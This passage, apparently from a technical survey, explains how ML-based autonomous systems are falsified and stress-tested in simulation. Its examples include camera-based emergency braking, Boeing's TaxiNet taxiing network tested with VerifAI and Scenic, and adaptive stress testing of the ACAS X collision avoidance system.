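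In a more extreme example from the competition, Part-X found counterexamples to CCx in all ten trials in the fixed format, yet Khandait and colleagues print both its lower and upper bounds as zero. They do not analyse the bounds. Rounding cannot explain the zeros, because random sampling falsified CCx in six of its ten trials. The run counts for random sampling imply a failure rate of about 0.07%, and the same table shows bounds smaller than that for other requirements.

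A likelier cause is the Gaussian process. In the fixed format, 40 numbers describe a CCx scenario, and Part-X had at most 2,000 runs to learn how ρ depends on them. Far from the scenarios already tried, a Gaussian process returns towards its average prediction, which is positive when most runs pass. Part-X measures the failing volume by checking the predictions at random points, and in 40 dimensions these points almost never land near the few counterexamples it has found. If the estimate is zero in every trial, the trials do not vary and the 95% interval shrinks to zero. On CCx, the plain random sample therefore gives the better estimate of how often the cars fail.

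## Emergency braking with a neural-network camera

The transmission model has two input signals, and ten numbers describe a whole run. A car with automatic emergency braking may also have a camera, and everything it might record can't be described so compactly. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a way to falsify such a system without searching through every possible image.

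The emergency-braking system has a camera, a neural network (the "detector") that determines whether a picture contains a car, a radar with a range of 30 metres, and a controller that works the brakes. Within 30 metres, the controller gets the distance from the radar. Beyond that, it relies on the detector to signal that something is ahead. Depending on speed and distance, the controller does nothing, warns the driver, brakes, or brakes at full force to soften an unavoidable crash. The system runs in a *closed loop*, meaning its actions change what it senses next.

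*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Dreossi and colleagues, describes the same system but requires the car to always stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle. The robustness value ρ is then the smallest distance between them during the run, minus 2. The simulations below required only that the car not hit the obstacle, so ρ there is just the smallest distance.

### Why not search the pixels?

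A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255. The number of possible pictures is 256 to the power of 1.8 million, which has more than four million digits, and nearly all of these pictures look like static. Sampling can't cover a useful share of them. Gradient methods can find small pixel changes that fool a detector, but such changes may never occur on a road unless an attacker makes them.

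Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia vary the scene instead. Three numbers between 0 and 1 set the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. They range from (0, 0, 0), where the car is on the left, close by, in a dark picture, to (1, 1, 1), where it is on the right, far away, in a bright picture. A program uses these numbers to draw the car on a desert road. Since the program places the car, the car's position is already known and nobody has to label the picture. However, the search can find only errors that occur in scenes the three numbers can produce, so it would miss a detector's failure in rain.

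### Compositional falsification

The method, *compositional falsification*, analyses the braking system and the detector separately and then combines the results. The obstacle is a stationary car, and each run starts 0 to 60 metres away from it at a speed of 0 to 40 mph.

1. Replace the detector with a perfect one. Simulate the car and find the set U⁺ of starting speeds and distances from which it meets the requirement.
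2. Replace the detector with one that is always wrong, and find the corresponding set U⁻.
3. Take the difference, U⁺ \ U⁻. This is the *region of uncertainty*, where the car is safe with a perfect detector but not with a useless one.
4. Generate pictures that match the distances in this region, spread evenly over the three scene numbers, and note which ones the real detector gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole system, with the real detector, on those pictures. If ρ is negative, the scenario is a counterexample. If not, update the region and go back to step 4.

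Steps 1 and 2 need no pictures, so the search covers only two numbers. They also show where the detector's quality makes no difference. For example, a car that starts 4.88 metres from the obstacle at 4 mph or more will crash however good its detector is.

The two extremes cover every real detector only if intermittent errors are never worse than constant ones. That is plausible for a detector that outputs yes or no, but an output that switches back and forth could disrupt a controller in ways that a constant error does not.

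Step 4 can use the Halton sequence instead of random points, which would leave gaps and clumps. In one dimension the sequence runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, filling in the gaps as it goes. The sixth point is 3/8, because 6 is 110 in binary, and reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point gives 0.011, or 3/8. Each further dimension uses a different prime number as its base.

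Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia tried two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, which had learned from the ImageNet photo collection. On 1,000 evenly spread pictures, AlexNet did best when the car was in one of the two lanes and tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They then simulated the braking system with AlexNet as its detector:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Detector | ρ (metres) |
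|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mph | 45 m | misses the car | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | sees the car | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | misses the car | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | sees the car | 12.41 |
| 25 mph | 40 m | misses the car | −24.60 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | misses the car | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | misses the car | 9.93 |

The two runs at 27 mph differ only in the obstacle's sideways position in the picture. That difference is enough to change AlexNet's output, which determines whether the car crashes. In the last two rows the detector is also wrong, but the car stops in time.

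The table has no values between −23.86 and 7.67. Presumably the simulated car drives through the obstacle instead of stopping on impact, so ρ jumps as soon as the car brakes too late.

### When a detector error does no harm

Dreossi and colleagues use two pictures in which Inception-v3 missed the car to distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. In one, the car is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it is close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, so missing it could break the 2-metre requirement.

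Even the dangerous-looking picture must be tested in the closed loop. The 2017 paper describes an isolated Inception-v3 error, probably the one in this picture, on a car towards the left of the road and 4.88 metres away. The controller uses the radar at that distance, so the error did not affect the result. The same error could be fatal in a car that relies only on its camera.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia also built a braking system with a camera and no radar, in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. They trained its network to detect cows using 800 pictures, and it was right on 95% of another 200. They varied the cow's sideways position and angle, and the amount of red in the picture, then ran simulations with the pictures that the network got wrong. The car hit the cow in most of these simulations.

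### Retraining on the failures

An obvious remedy is to add the misclassified pictures to the training set and retrain the network. Dreossi and colleagues did this for the cow detector, once with each of two loss functions. Both new networks scored about 92% on the validation pictures, but with either one the car still hit a cow placed in a difficult position. It hit the cow at a lower speed than before, apparently because the new networks recognized the cow sooner, though Dreossi and colleagues do not report the speeds.

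The added pictures were the ones the original network got wrong in its test set, which would be about ten at 95% accuracy on 200 pictures. Adding ten pictures to a training set of 800 is a weak test of whether retraining works.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) ran a larger experiment in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*. Their network, squeezeDet, draws a box around each car it detects in a picture. Their picture generator has 14 settings, including the background, the number of cars (one to three), the cars' positions, brightness and contrast. *Precision* is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and *recall* is the share of real cars that it finds. A picture counts as a counterexample if either is below 75%.

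They trained squeezeDet on 1,500 random pictures from the generator, and it reached 98% precision and recall on 750 others. They then searched the generator's settings for counterexamples, added some to the training set, trained again, and tested each new network on counterexamples that they had held back:

| Added to the 1,500 training pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
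| 750 cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 counterexamples from the cross-entropy method | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 250 counterexamples from error tables | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The first row is low because the test consists of pictures that the original network got wrong. Almost any retrained network would do better on them, so it is fairer to compare the counterexamples with the altered copies. Counterexamples improved precision by 7 to 10 percentage points more than the same number of copies did.

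The *error tables* in the last row list the settings behind each counterexample to reveal patterns. In one set of 500 counterexamples, the network repeatedly missed white cars driving away on forest roads. When the testers restricted the search to such patterns, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 of these pictures worked about as well as retraining on 750 random ones.

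The testers also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. Finding counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They treat the increasing search time as an informal sign of growing assurance. Because they sampled at random, the longer searches do suggest that errors occupied a smaller share of the generator's settings, but they are not evidence about real photographs, which the experiment did not include. Precision on the first round's counterexamples rose from 70% to 82% and then 86% over two rounds of retraining, but fell to 84% after the third.

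The procedure resembles a slow form of adversarial training, but it accepts any picture the network gets wrong instead of looking for the worst one, and it finishes training before it searches again. It also does not check whether an error would cause a crash, and Dreossi and colleagues left retraining on system-level failures to future work. The procedure became part of *VERIFAI* (2019), a falsification toolkit that researchers later used to test and retrain an aircraft taxiing network.

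### Covering arrays

Compositional falsification starts with the detector's errors and then checks which ones cause a crash. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) search the closed loop directly in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. Their simulated car drives down a one-way street between parked cars while a pedestrian steps out, crosses in front of it and turns back. The car has only a camera and uses squeezeDet as its detector.

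Sixteen parameters define the scenario. Thirteen are choices from a list, such as the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. The other three, the starting positions of two cars and the pedestrian's speed, are continuous. Even with four values for each continuous parameter, there are 31 billion combinations.

A *covering array* is a short list of tests in which every combination of any two settings appears at least once. The settings here form 2,562 pairs, such as a white first car with fog. Each test contains 120 pairs, and 47 tests can cover them all. A covering array can miss failures that require three particular settings at once, unless the tester builds a longer one that covers triples.

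Pairs of scene properties matter because a detector's errors may depend on how those properties combine. A later paper, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019), describes a scene in which the network detects both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When both colours change to white, it misses the car. With a different model of white car, it detects the car and misses the pedestrian, so the car's colour alone does not explain the first error.

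### Glancing collisions

Crashes were easy to find with the simple controller in the 2018 tests, so Tuncali and colleagues looked for *glancing* counterexamples, in which the car only just hits something. They did this by minimizing |ρ| instead of ρ. In their set-up, a large negative ρ means a crash at high speed, while a value near 0 means a light bump or a near miss.

Each search could use up to 200 runs. It began with the 47 tests in the covering array and kept the list choices from the test with ρ closest to 0. It then adjusted the three continuous parameters by simulated annealing, moving on to the next-best test after at most 50 runs. Over 20 trials, Tuncali and colleagues found that this method reached values of ρ closer to 0 on average than random sampling did, whether or not the random sampling started from a covering array.

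The worst case is often less useful to a designer than a boundary case. If a pedestrian steps out right in front of a fast car, no detector or controller can prevent the crash. Near the boundary, slightly earlier detection or slightly harder braking changes the outcome, so the designer has something to improve. In one test from the covering array, the detector missed a white car ahead, but the vehicle steered around it. Simulated annealing kept the colours and models fixed, changed the continuous parameters, and found a run in which the same kind of error led to a rear-end collision. A tester still needs the lowest ρ to learn how bad a crash can get, because boundary cases reveal little about that.

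To identify crashes that are the detector's fault, the 2019 tests add a requirement that a sensor fault should not lead to a collision. A run violates this requirement if the car fails to detect or correctly locate a visible object for some time and hits it shortly afterwards. Tuncali and colleagues ran 195 tests from a covering array in a scenario with a pedestrian crossing from behind a parked car. The car hit something in 67 of them, and 67 violated the sensor-fault requirement. Since a violation requires a collision, all 67 collisions must have followed a period of poor detection. Simulated annealing, with up to 300 more runs for each requirement, found 5 more collisions and 12 more violations of the sensor-fault requirement.

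Tuncali and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that the detector caused the crash. The car travels at 10 to 30 metres per second and is 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. At the top speed that is 42 metres, but stopping takes 46 metres even with very hard braking (9.8 metres per second squared). Some of the collisions may therefore have been unavoidable by then. Rerunning them with a perfect detector, as in step 1 of compositional falsification, would help show which ones.

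### Perception in later closed-loop tests

More recent tests use more realistic images. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) introduced a simulator that uses recordings of real drives to generate what the camera would see as the car moves. Two leading driving networks failed severely in its dangerous scenarios even though they perceived their surroundings accurately. Good perception therefore does not guarantee safe driving, just as a detector error does not always cause a crash. The simulator's score, which *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) also used, gives credit for reducing the speed of an impact as well as for avoiding one, so the retrained cow detector would count as an improvement.

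Other testers replace camera images with the true positions of objects from the simulator, then add the kinds of errors that a detector makes. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an emergency braking study that used this method and argued that photorealism may be unnecessary if the errors have realistic statistics. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) used a similar shortcut to compare testing methods, but not to replace high-fidelity simulation. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports that practitioners considered perception particularly difficult to test and warned that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for perception.

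Researchers have also developed ways to weigh detector errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates a false detection by the unnecessary braking it causes and a missed object by how hard the car must then brake to avoid it. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) separately counts collisions that braking could have prevented. It excludes side and rear impacts and requires the need to brake to arise early enough, which means at least about 2.1 seconds before contact for a car at 10 metres per second. Most collisions on its 155 simulated routes did not meet these conditions.

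*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) lists 12 at-fault collisions that remained in simulation after the developers added emergency braking. In some, the estimated distance to the car ahead stuck at about 4.4 metres, so the system did not register that the gap was closing. The developers suspect that the car's own bonnet hid the wheels of the car ahead. In another, a sudden jump in the estimated distance reset the system's record of the obstacle, and braking began only about half a second before impact. A detector that is always wrong would not reproduce this kind of intermittent error. In a glancing collision, the car braked from 9.2 to 0.7 metres per second but still touched the obstacle.

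## An aircraft taxiing system, tested and then retrained

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how a team at Berkeley, working with Boeing engineers, used VerifAI to test the system, diagnose its failures and retrain it. Boeing provided the network without describing its training images, so the testers did not know in advance where its gaps might be. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The numbers below come from that copy.

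The camera is on the right wing and faces forward. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the *cross-track error* (how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline) and the *heading error* (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The flight simulator X-Plane draws the pictures and simulates the aircraft's motion, so the tests run in a closed loop.

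Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Many of the tests started it up to 8 metres away, so for these the testers weakened the specification. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. They wrote this in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, as "eventually, within 10 seconds, always". The robustness value is then the margin from the best starting moment in the first 10 seconds. Since a later start leaves fewer moments at which the aircraft can stray, the best one is always 10 seconds, and the formula reduces to

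$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_{10 \le t \le 30} |\text{cross-track error}(t)|$$

If ρ is −0.5, the aircraft was at some point 2 metres from the centreline after the first 10 seconds.

### Describing a runway in Scenic

Six parameters define a scenario:

| Scenario parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Heading | up to 30° either side of the centreline |
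| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two-thirds of scenarios, otherwise 25% to 100% |

The testers chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. A violation is therefore a real fault, whereas some of the pedestrian collisions in Tuncali and colleagues' tests may have been unavoidable.

Rain and clouds are not independent, because only some of X-Plane's cloud types can produce rain. A plain box of ranges cannot express this, but Scenic can. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, which means that a program in it describes a distribution over scenes and each execution draws one scene. This line places the aircraft:

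```
ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ (0, 2000), facing (-30, 30) deg
```

Each pair of numbers in brackets stands for a random value in that range, and the @ sign joins the sideways position to the distance along the runway. A program can also include requirements that every scene must meet. Scenic discards any scene that breaks one and draws another.

VerifAI uses the Scenic program as follows:

1. A sampler picks a value for each parameter.
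2. VerifAI sends the values to the simulator, which sets up the scene and runs the system.
3. The simulator returns a record of the run, and a monitor computes ρ from it.
4. VerifAI stores the parameter values and ρ in a table. If the sampler is an *active* one, such as Bayesian optimization, it also uses ρ to choose the next scenario. *Passive* samplers, such as uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, ignore it.

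Scenic programs originally defined a fixed distribution, so an active sampler had nothing to adjust. For the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues added parameters that an external sampler sets. For example, a tester can now have the colours of two cars chosen at random while Bayesian optimization chooses the distance between them.

### Finding the causes of the failures

The testers simulated more than 4,000 random scenarios. The aircraft met the weakened specification in 55.2% of them and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. The main difficulty was explaining the roughly 1,800 counterexamples.

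Random sampling had covered the whole range of conditions, including those in which the aircraft did well, so the testers could plot ρ against each parameter and see where it dropped. VerifAI has tools for clustering counterexamples, but with only six parameters the plots were enough.

Almost all runs in the late morning met the specification, but those in the early morning consistently failed, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light. Performance was steady along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the simulator's images the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

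Clouds had a more puzzling effect, which changed with the time of day. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. A plot of ρ against cloud type alone could have hidden this, since the two effects could cancel out. When the testers compared pictures from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds. Bright light was not the problem, because the aircraft did very well at noon, before the shadow appears.

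To test whether the shadow was responsible, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. With shadows on, ρ fluctuated strongly through the afternoon, but the fluctuations disappeared without them.

This is better evidence than a plot, because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadows. The explanations for the early morning and the runway crossing were not tested this way. Dim light is a plausible cause, but early morning light also comes from a different direction. Brightening the early pictures and changing nothing else would help show whether dimness is the cause. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a later study of a TaxiNet controller, Chakraborty and Bansal investigated an error by using an artificial patch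 to cover a runway marking that the network had mistaken for the centreline.

The testers initially included a tyre mark on the runway as a parameter but dropped it because its effect was negligible.

They also reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, to find which part of the system was at fault. The aircraft then met the specification every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. This is the perfect-detector test from compositional falsification, applied after the search instead of before it.

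### Retraining on ordinary and difficult scenes

The testers then trained three new networks with the same training settings and training set size. They drew images for the first two from the scenario they had used for falsification, at random for one and with a Halton sequence for the other. For the third, they changed the scenario to produce more images of the crossing and the start of the runway, where the Halton-trained network was also weak.

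| Training pictures | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on randomly drawn images accounts for about 27 of the 31 percentage points between the original network and the best one, and a developer could have generated those images from the Scenic program without running any tests. Using the locations of the failures added 3 points to the Halton result. The training images and the test runs also came from the same scenario or a close variant of it, so the gains may partly reflect a better match between training and testing.

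With about 4,000 runs per network, sampling error could explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but not the one between 3.9% and 0.6%. However, Fremont and colleagues report only one network of each kind, so random variation in training could explain part of the second difference.

Ordinary retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the Halton-trained network still failed at the crossing. The extra pictures helped there. The third network rarely left the runway, although it typically strayed several metres from the centreline near the crossing. It did worse than the other two retrained networks over the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further improvement might require a larger training set.

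The testers had written the third scenario by hand. They also showed that a search could learn something similar, using VerifAI's *cross-entropy* sampler on the network trained with random draws. This sampler divides each parameter's range into intervals and gradually moves probability towards the intervals that produce failures. After about 1,200 runs, it had concentrated on much the same places:

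| Distance along the runway | Falsification scenario | Written by hand | Learned by the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | about 5% |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | 1% or less |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | about 95% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | 1% or less |

Training on these failures did not help, however. The testers took the network trained on random draws, enlarged its training set by 20% in three ways, and continued training. Adding more random pictures raised the share of runs that met the specification from 82% to 85%. Adding pictures from the learned distribution left it at 82%, and adding only pictures of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

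This result seems to conflict with the car detector experiment in the previous section, where adding counterexamples worked better than adding altered copies of old pictures. But the two experiments differ in how they measured success: that one used held-back counterexamples, while this one used the whole scenario. This one also compared counterexamples with new random pictures, which contain more information than altered copies. A developer who adds counterexamples should therefore compare the result with adding the same number of ordinary examples, and test on ordinary scenes as well as difficult ones.

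### Searching the retrained network again

The testers evaluated the network trained on random draws and the original network on about the same number of random runs, so their failure rates are comparable, but only for this runway and these six parameters. Even the best network failed in 14% of random runs. Fremont and colleagues call this rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

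The study shows less about the worst case. The testers ran the cross-entropy search only on the network trained on random draws, not on the original, so there is no before-and-after comparison under a guided search. They also completed only one cycle of testing and retraining, whereas adversarial training repeats its search throughout training.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) reports the same analysis repeated after retraining. The researchers used a public version of TaxiNet and looked for every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds. For each state, they needed the smallest distance to the runway's edge during the run, which is the robustness value of "always stay on the runway".

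The researchers estimated that simulating a million starting states would take about 70 days. Instead, they recorded the steering command at about a million states and trained a second neural network to predict the smallest distance. An equation from control theory links the values at neighbouring states, and the training penalized predictions that violated it. Each analysis took about 15 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running TaxiNet on them. The network only approximates the smallest distance, so the failure regions are also estimates.

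They added pictures from the failure region to the training data, retrained TaxiNet and recomputed the region, which had shrunk by 20%. However, testing only on the old counterexamples would have missed two problems. At a second airport, the retrained network did worse than the original from some starting states. It also still steered the aircraft off the runway where another runway merged from the right, a feature missing from the added pictures.

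Chakraborty and colleagues also tried leaving TaxiNet unchanged and adding a classifier that slows the aircraft, or stops it if necessary, whenever a picture looks dangerous. This reduced the failure region from 25.75% to 14.83% of the starting states, a larger reduction than retraining achieved, but it made taxiing slower. They trained the classifier on failures of the whole system rather than on TaxiNet's own errors, because the aircraft recovered from some large errors and left the runway after some small ones.

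Other researchers have tried to prove properties of taxiing networks. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses a benchmark system based on TaxiNet, in which a small neural network replaces the camera and imitates its pictures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a similar network, whose four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation in the picture. A proof that uses such a network covers every picture the network can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

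Boeing has tested automated taxiing with a real Cessna Caravan. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated its experimental machine-learning system as part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on how to regulate safety-related AI.

### VerifAI and Scenic since 2020

The cross-entropy sampler's narrow focus is a drawback for diagnosis. On the retrained TaxiNet, it put about 95% of its probability on the area around the crossing, where it would rarely come across a different kind of failure. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler that keeps exploring. For each parameter, it chooses the interval j with the highest score

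$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}$$

where μ̂ⱼ is the share of runs in that interval that produced counterexamples, Tⱼ is the number of those runs, and t is the number of runs so far. After 1,000 runs, an interval with 30 counterexamples in 100 tries scores 0.67. One with no counterexamples in 10 tries scores 1.18, so the sampler tries it next. In driving tests, this sampler found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy, but they were more varied.

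The new version of VerifAI can also rank several requirements by importance and run several simulations at once. In one test, a car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five others at an intersection, and the testers wanted a run that broke all five requirements. When they treated this as a single goal, cross-entropy found no such run. The new sampler, which builds up from runs that break only some of the requirements, found one when it used a ranking and five parallel simulators.

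*Scenic* (2020) extended the Scenic language from still scenes to scenarios in which cars and pedestrians act over time. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) added three-dimensional shapes. Earlier versions treated the world as flat, so they counted a robot vacuum cleaner under a table as a collision. With the new version, the researchers tested whether a vacuum cleaner could cover a third of a cluttered room in 5 minutes. It failed in up to 44% of runs when there were 16 toys on the floor. Scenic 3 also accounts for objects that block the view, which helps when training a detector because a car hidden behind a building should not be labelled "visible".

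Recent work has turned from finding failures to estimating how often they occur. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines simulation with formal proofs about a system's parts. In its emergency-braking example, the car uses the median of distance estimates from a radar, a laser and a camera. Under conditions where the manufacturers guarantee the accuracy of both the radar and the laser, the median is accurate even if the camera's estimate is wrong, so a proof replaces testing. All the simulations can then be run under the other conditions.

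*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built on VerifAI, that splits the route instead of the system. It simulates straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves separately, then combines the results to estimate how often a car would meet a requirement on a longer route. For a rule against driving slowly for too long, the estimates were within about 5 percentage points of those from simulating the full routes. In one case with another requirement, the difference was almost 12 points. The method depends on starting each short simulation with speeds and positions similar to those the car has when it leaves the previous stretch of road.

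Scenarios may also become easier to write. ScenicRules, a driving benchmark written in Scenic, includes a program that uses a language model to turn crash reports into executable scenarios.

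## Aircraft collision avoidance and the most likely failure

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, which tracks other aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend if one gets too close. No such system can prevent every collision, because a nearby pilot can always swerve into the aircraft's path at the last moment. Developers therefore learn more from the most likely failures than from arbitrary ones.

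In the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the existing aircraft collision avoidance system, TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* introduced *adaptive stress testing*, a search for the most likely failures of ACAS X. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the method in full in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and report what it found in ACAS X prototypes.

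### The simulated encounter

The target failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each search starts from fixed positions and simulates up to 50 seconds of flight. For two aircraft, the starting positions come from a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar records. For three, the aircraft start on a circle and fly towards its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds.

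Every second, the simulator draws three *disturbances* for each pilot from the traffic model: a change of speed, a rate of climb and a rate of turn. An encounter between two aircraft can have up to 300 disturbances. When ACAS X issues an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the pilot carries on as before for 5 seconds and then follows it exactly, while the speed and turns remain random. The simulated sensors have no noise, so the pilots' flying is the only source of randomness.

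### A reward for likely collisions

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a game in which an adversary picks the disturbances x one step at a time and collects a reward:

$$
R = \begin{cases}
R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near collision} \\
-d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\
\log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}
\end{cases}
$$

Here s is the state of the simulation, p(x | s) is the likelihood of the disturbance x under the traffic model, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run. Summing log p(x | s) over a run gives the log-likelihood of the whole disturbance sequence. The distance d helps guide the search before it has found a failure, much as the robustness value does in falsification. After the search finds a failure, only likelihood matters, because R_E is the same for every near collision, however close.

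The reward for a collision must outweigh the penalty for the unlikely flying needed to cause one. Otherwise the search would return ordinary flights that end in a miss. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) avoids this by making the penalty for a miss infinite. With a finite penalty, the tester has to decide how many units of log-likelihood a foot of miss distance should equal, which is another form of the scale problem from the transmission benchmark.

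### Two failures and an ordinary flight

Suppose, for illustration, that two aircraft must stay 500 feet apart and that only three encounters are possible:

| Encounter | Closest approach | ρ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other pilot suddenly dives at the aircraft | 20 ft | −480 | 1 in a billion |
| The aircraft cross in altitude before the pilots respond | 450 ft | −50 | 1 in 100,000 |
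| The aircraft pass normally | 2,000 ft | 1,500 | 1 in 100 |

A search for the lowest ρ returns the dive. With R_E set to 0, the stress-testing reward is −20.7 for the dive, −11.5 for the altitude crossing and about −2,005 for the normal pass, so adaptive stress testing returns the altitude crossing. The crossing is 10,000 times as likely as the dive, so its expected harm would be 100 times the dive's even if the dive did 100 times as much harm when it occurred.

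Corso and colleagues describe two other ways to put likelihood into the cost that the search minimizes. The first uses ρ until a run fails and −p afterwards, and with it the search also returns the altitude crossing. The second, which they suggest may be easier to optimize, is ρ − λp, where the tester chooses the weight λ. In this example, no value of λ makes the search return the altitude crossing. Below about 198,000 the dive has the lowest cost, and above that the normal pass does, because it is so much more probable than the others. If log p replaces p, the search returns the altitude crossing for any λ between about 47 and 224.

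### A tree of random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not read, but they could control the simulator's random number generator. A number called a *seed* determines what the generator produces, so replaying the same seeds from the start always reproduces the same moment in the encounter.

The search builds a tree in which each level is one second of flight and each branch is a seed. (In ForeSee, the branches were parts of a formula.) It repeats these steps:

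1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and move down the tree. At a point visited N times before, try a new random seed if there are fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there already. After 100 visits, this allows about 25.
2. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + 100√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward that followed it and n is the number of times the search has tried it.
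3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Use the total reward to update Q for every seed on the path, and keep the best run so far.

Each new seed draws a disturbance from the traffic model, so most of the options at each second are ordinary flying. The search is for a sequence of these options that ends in a failure.

### The near collisions it found

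Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 simulations each, and found a near collision in 25. The search steers towards collisions and the starting positions already made them more likely, so these figures are not failure rates. With the same computing time, plain random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

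In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the 5-second delay, so a pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred sharply against the advisory, or suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft about to pass safely above or below. Lee and colleagues think such aggressive flying is even rarer than the traffic model predicts. ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator leaves out the effect of these alerts.

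The most useful result was an encounter between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. Here all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them the same rate of climb, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. This encounter had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for one in which an aircraft was trapped between two others. The ratio suggests that the coordination failure should be fixed first, although a density is not a probability. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

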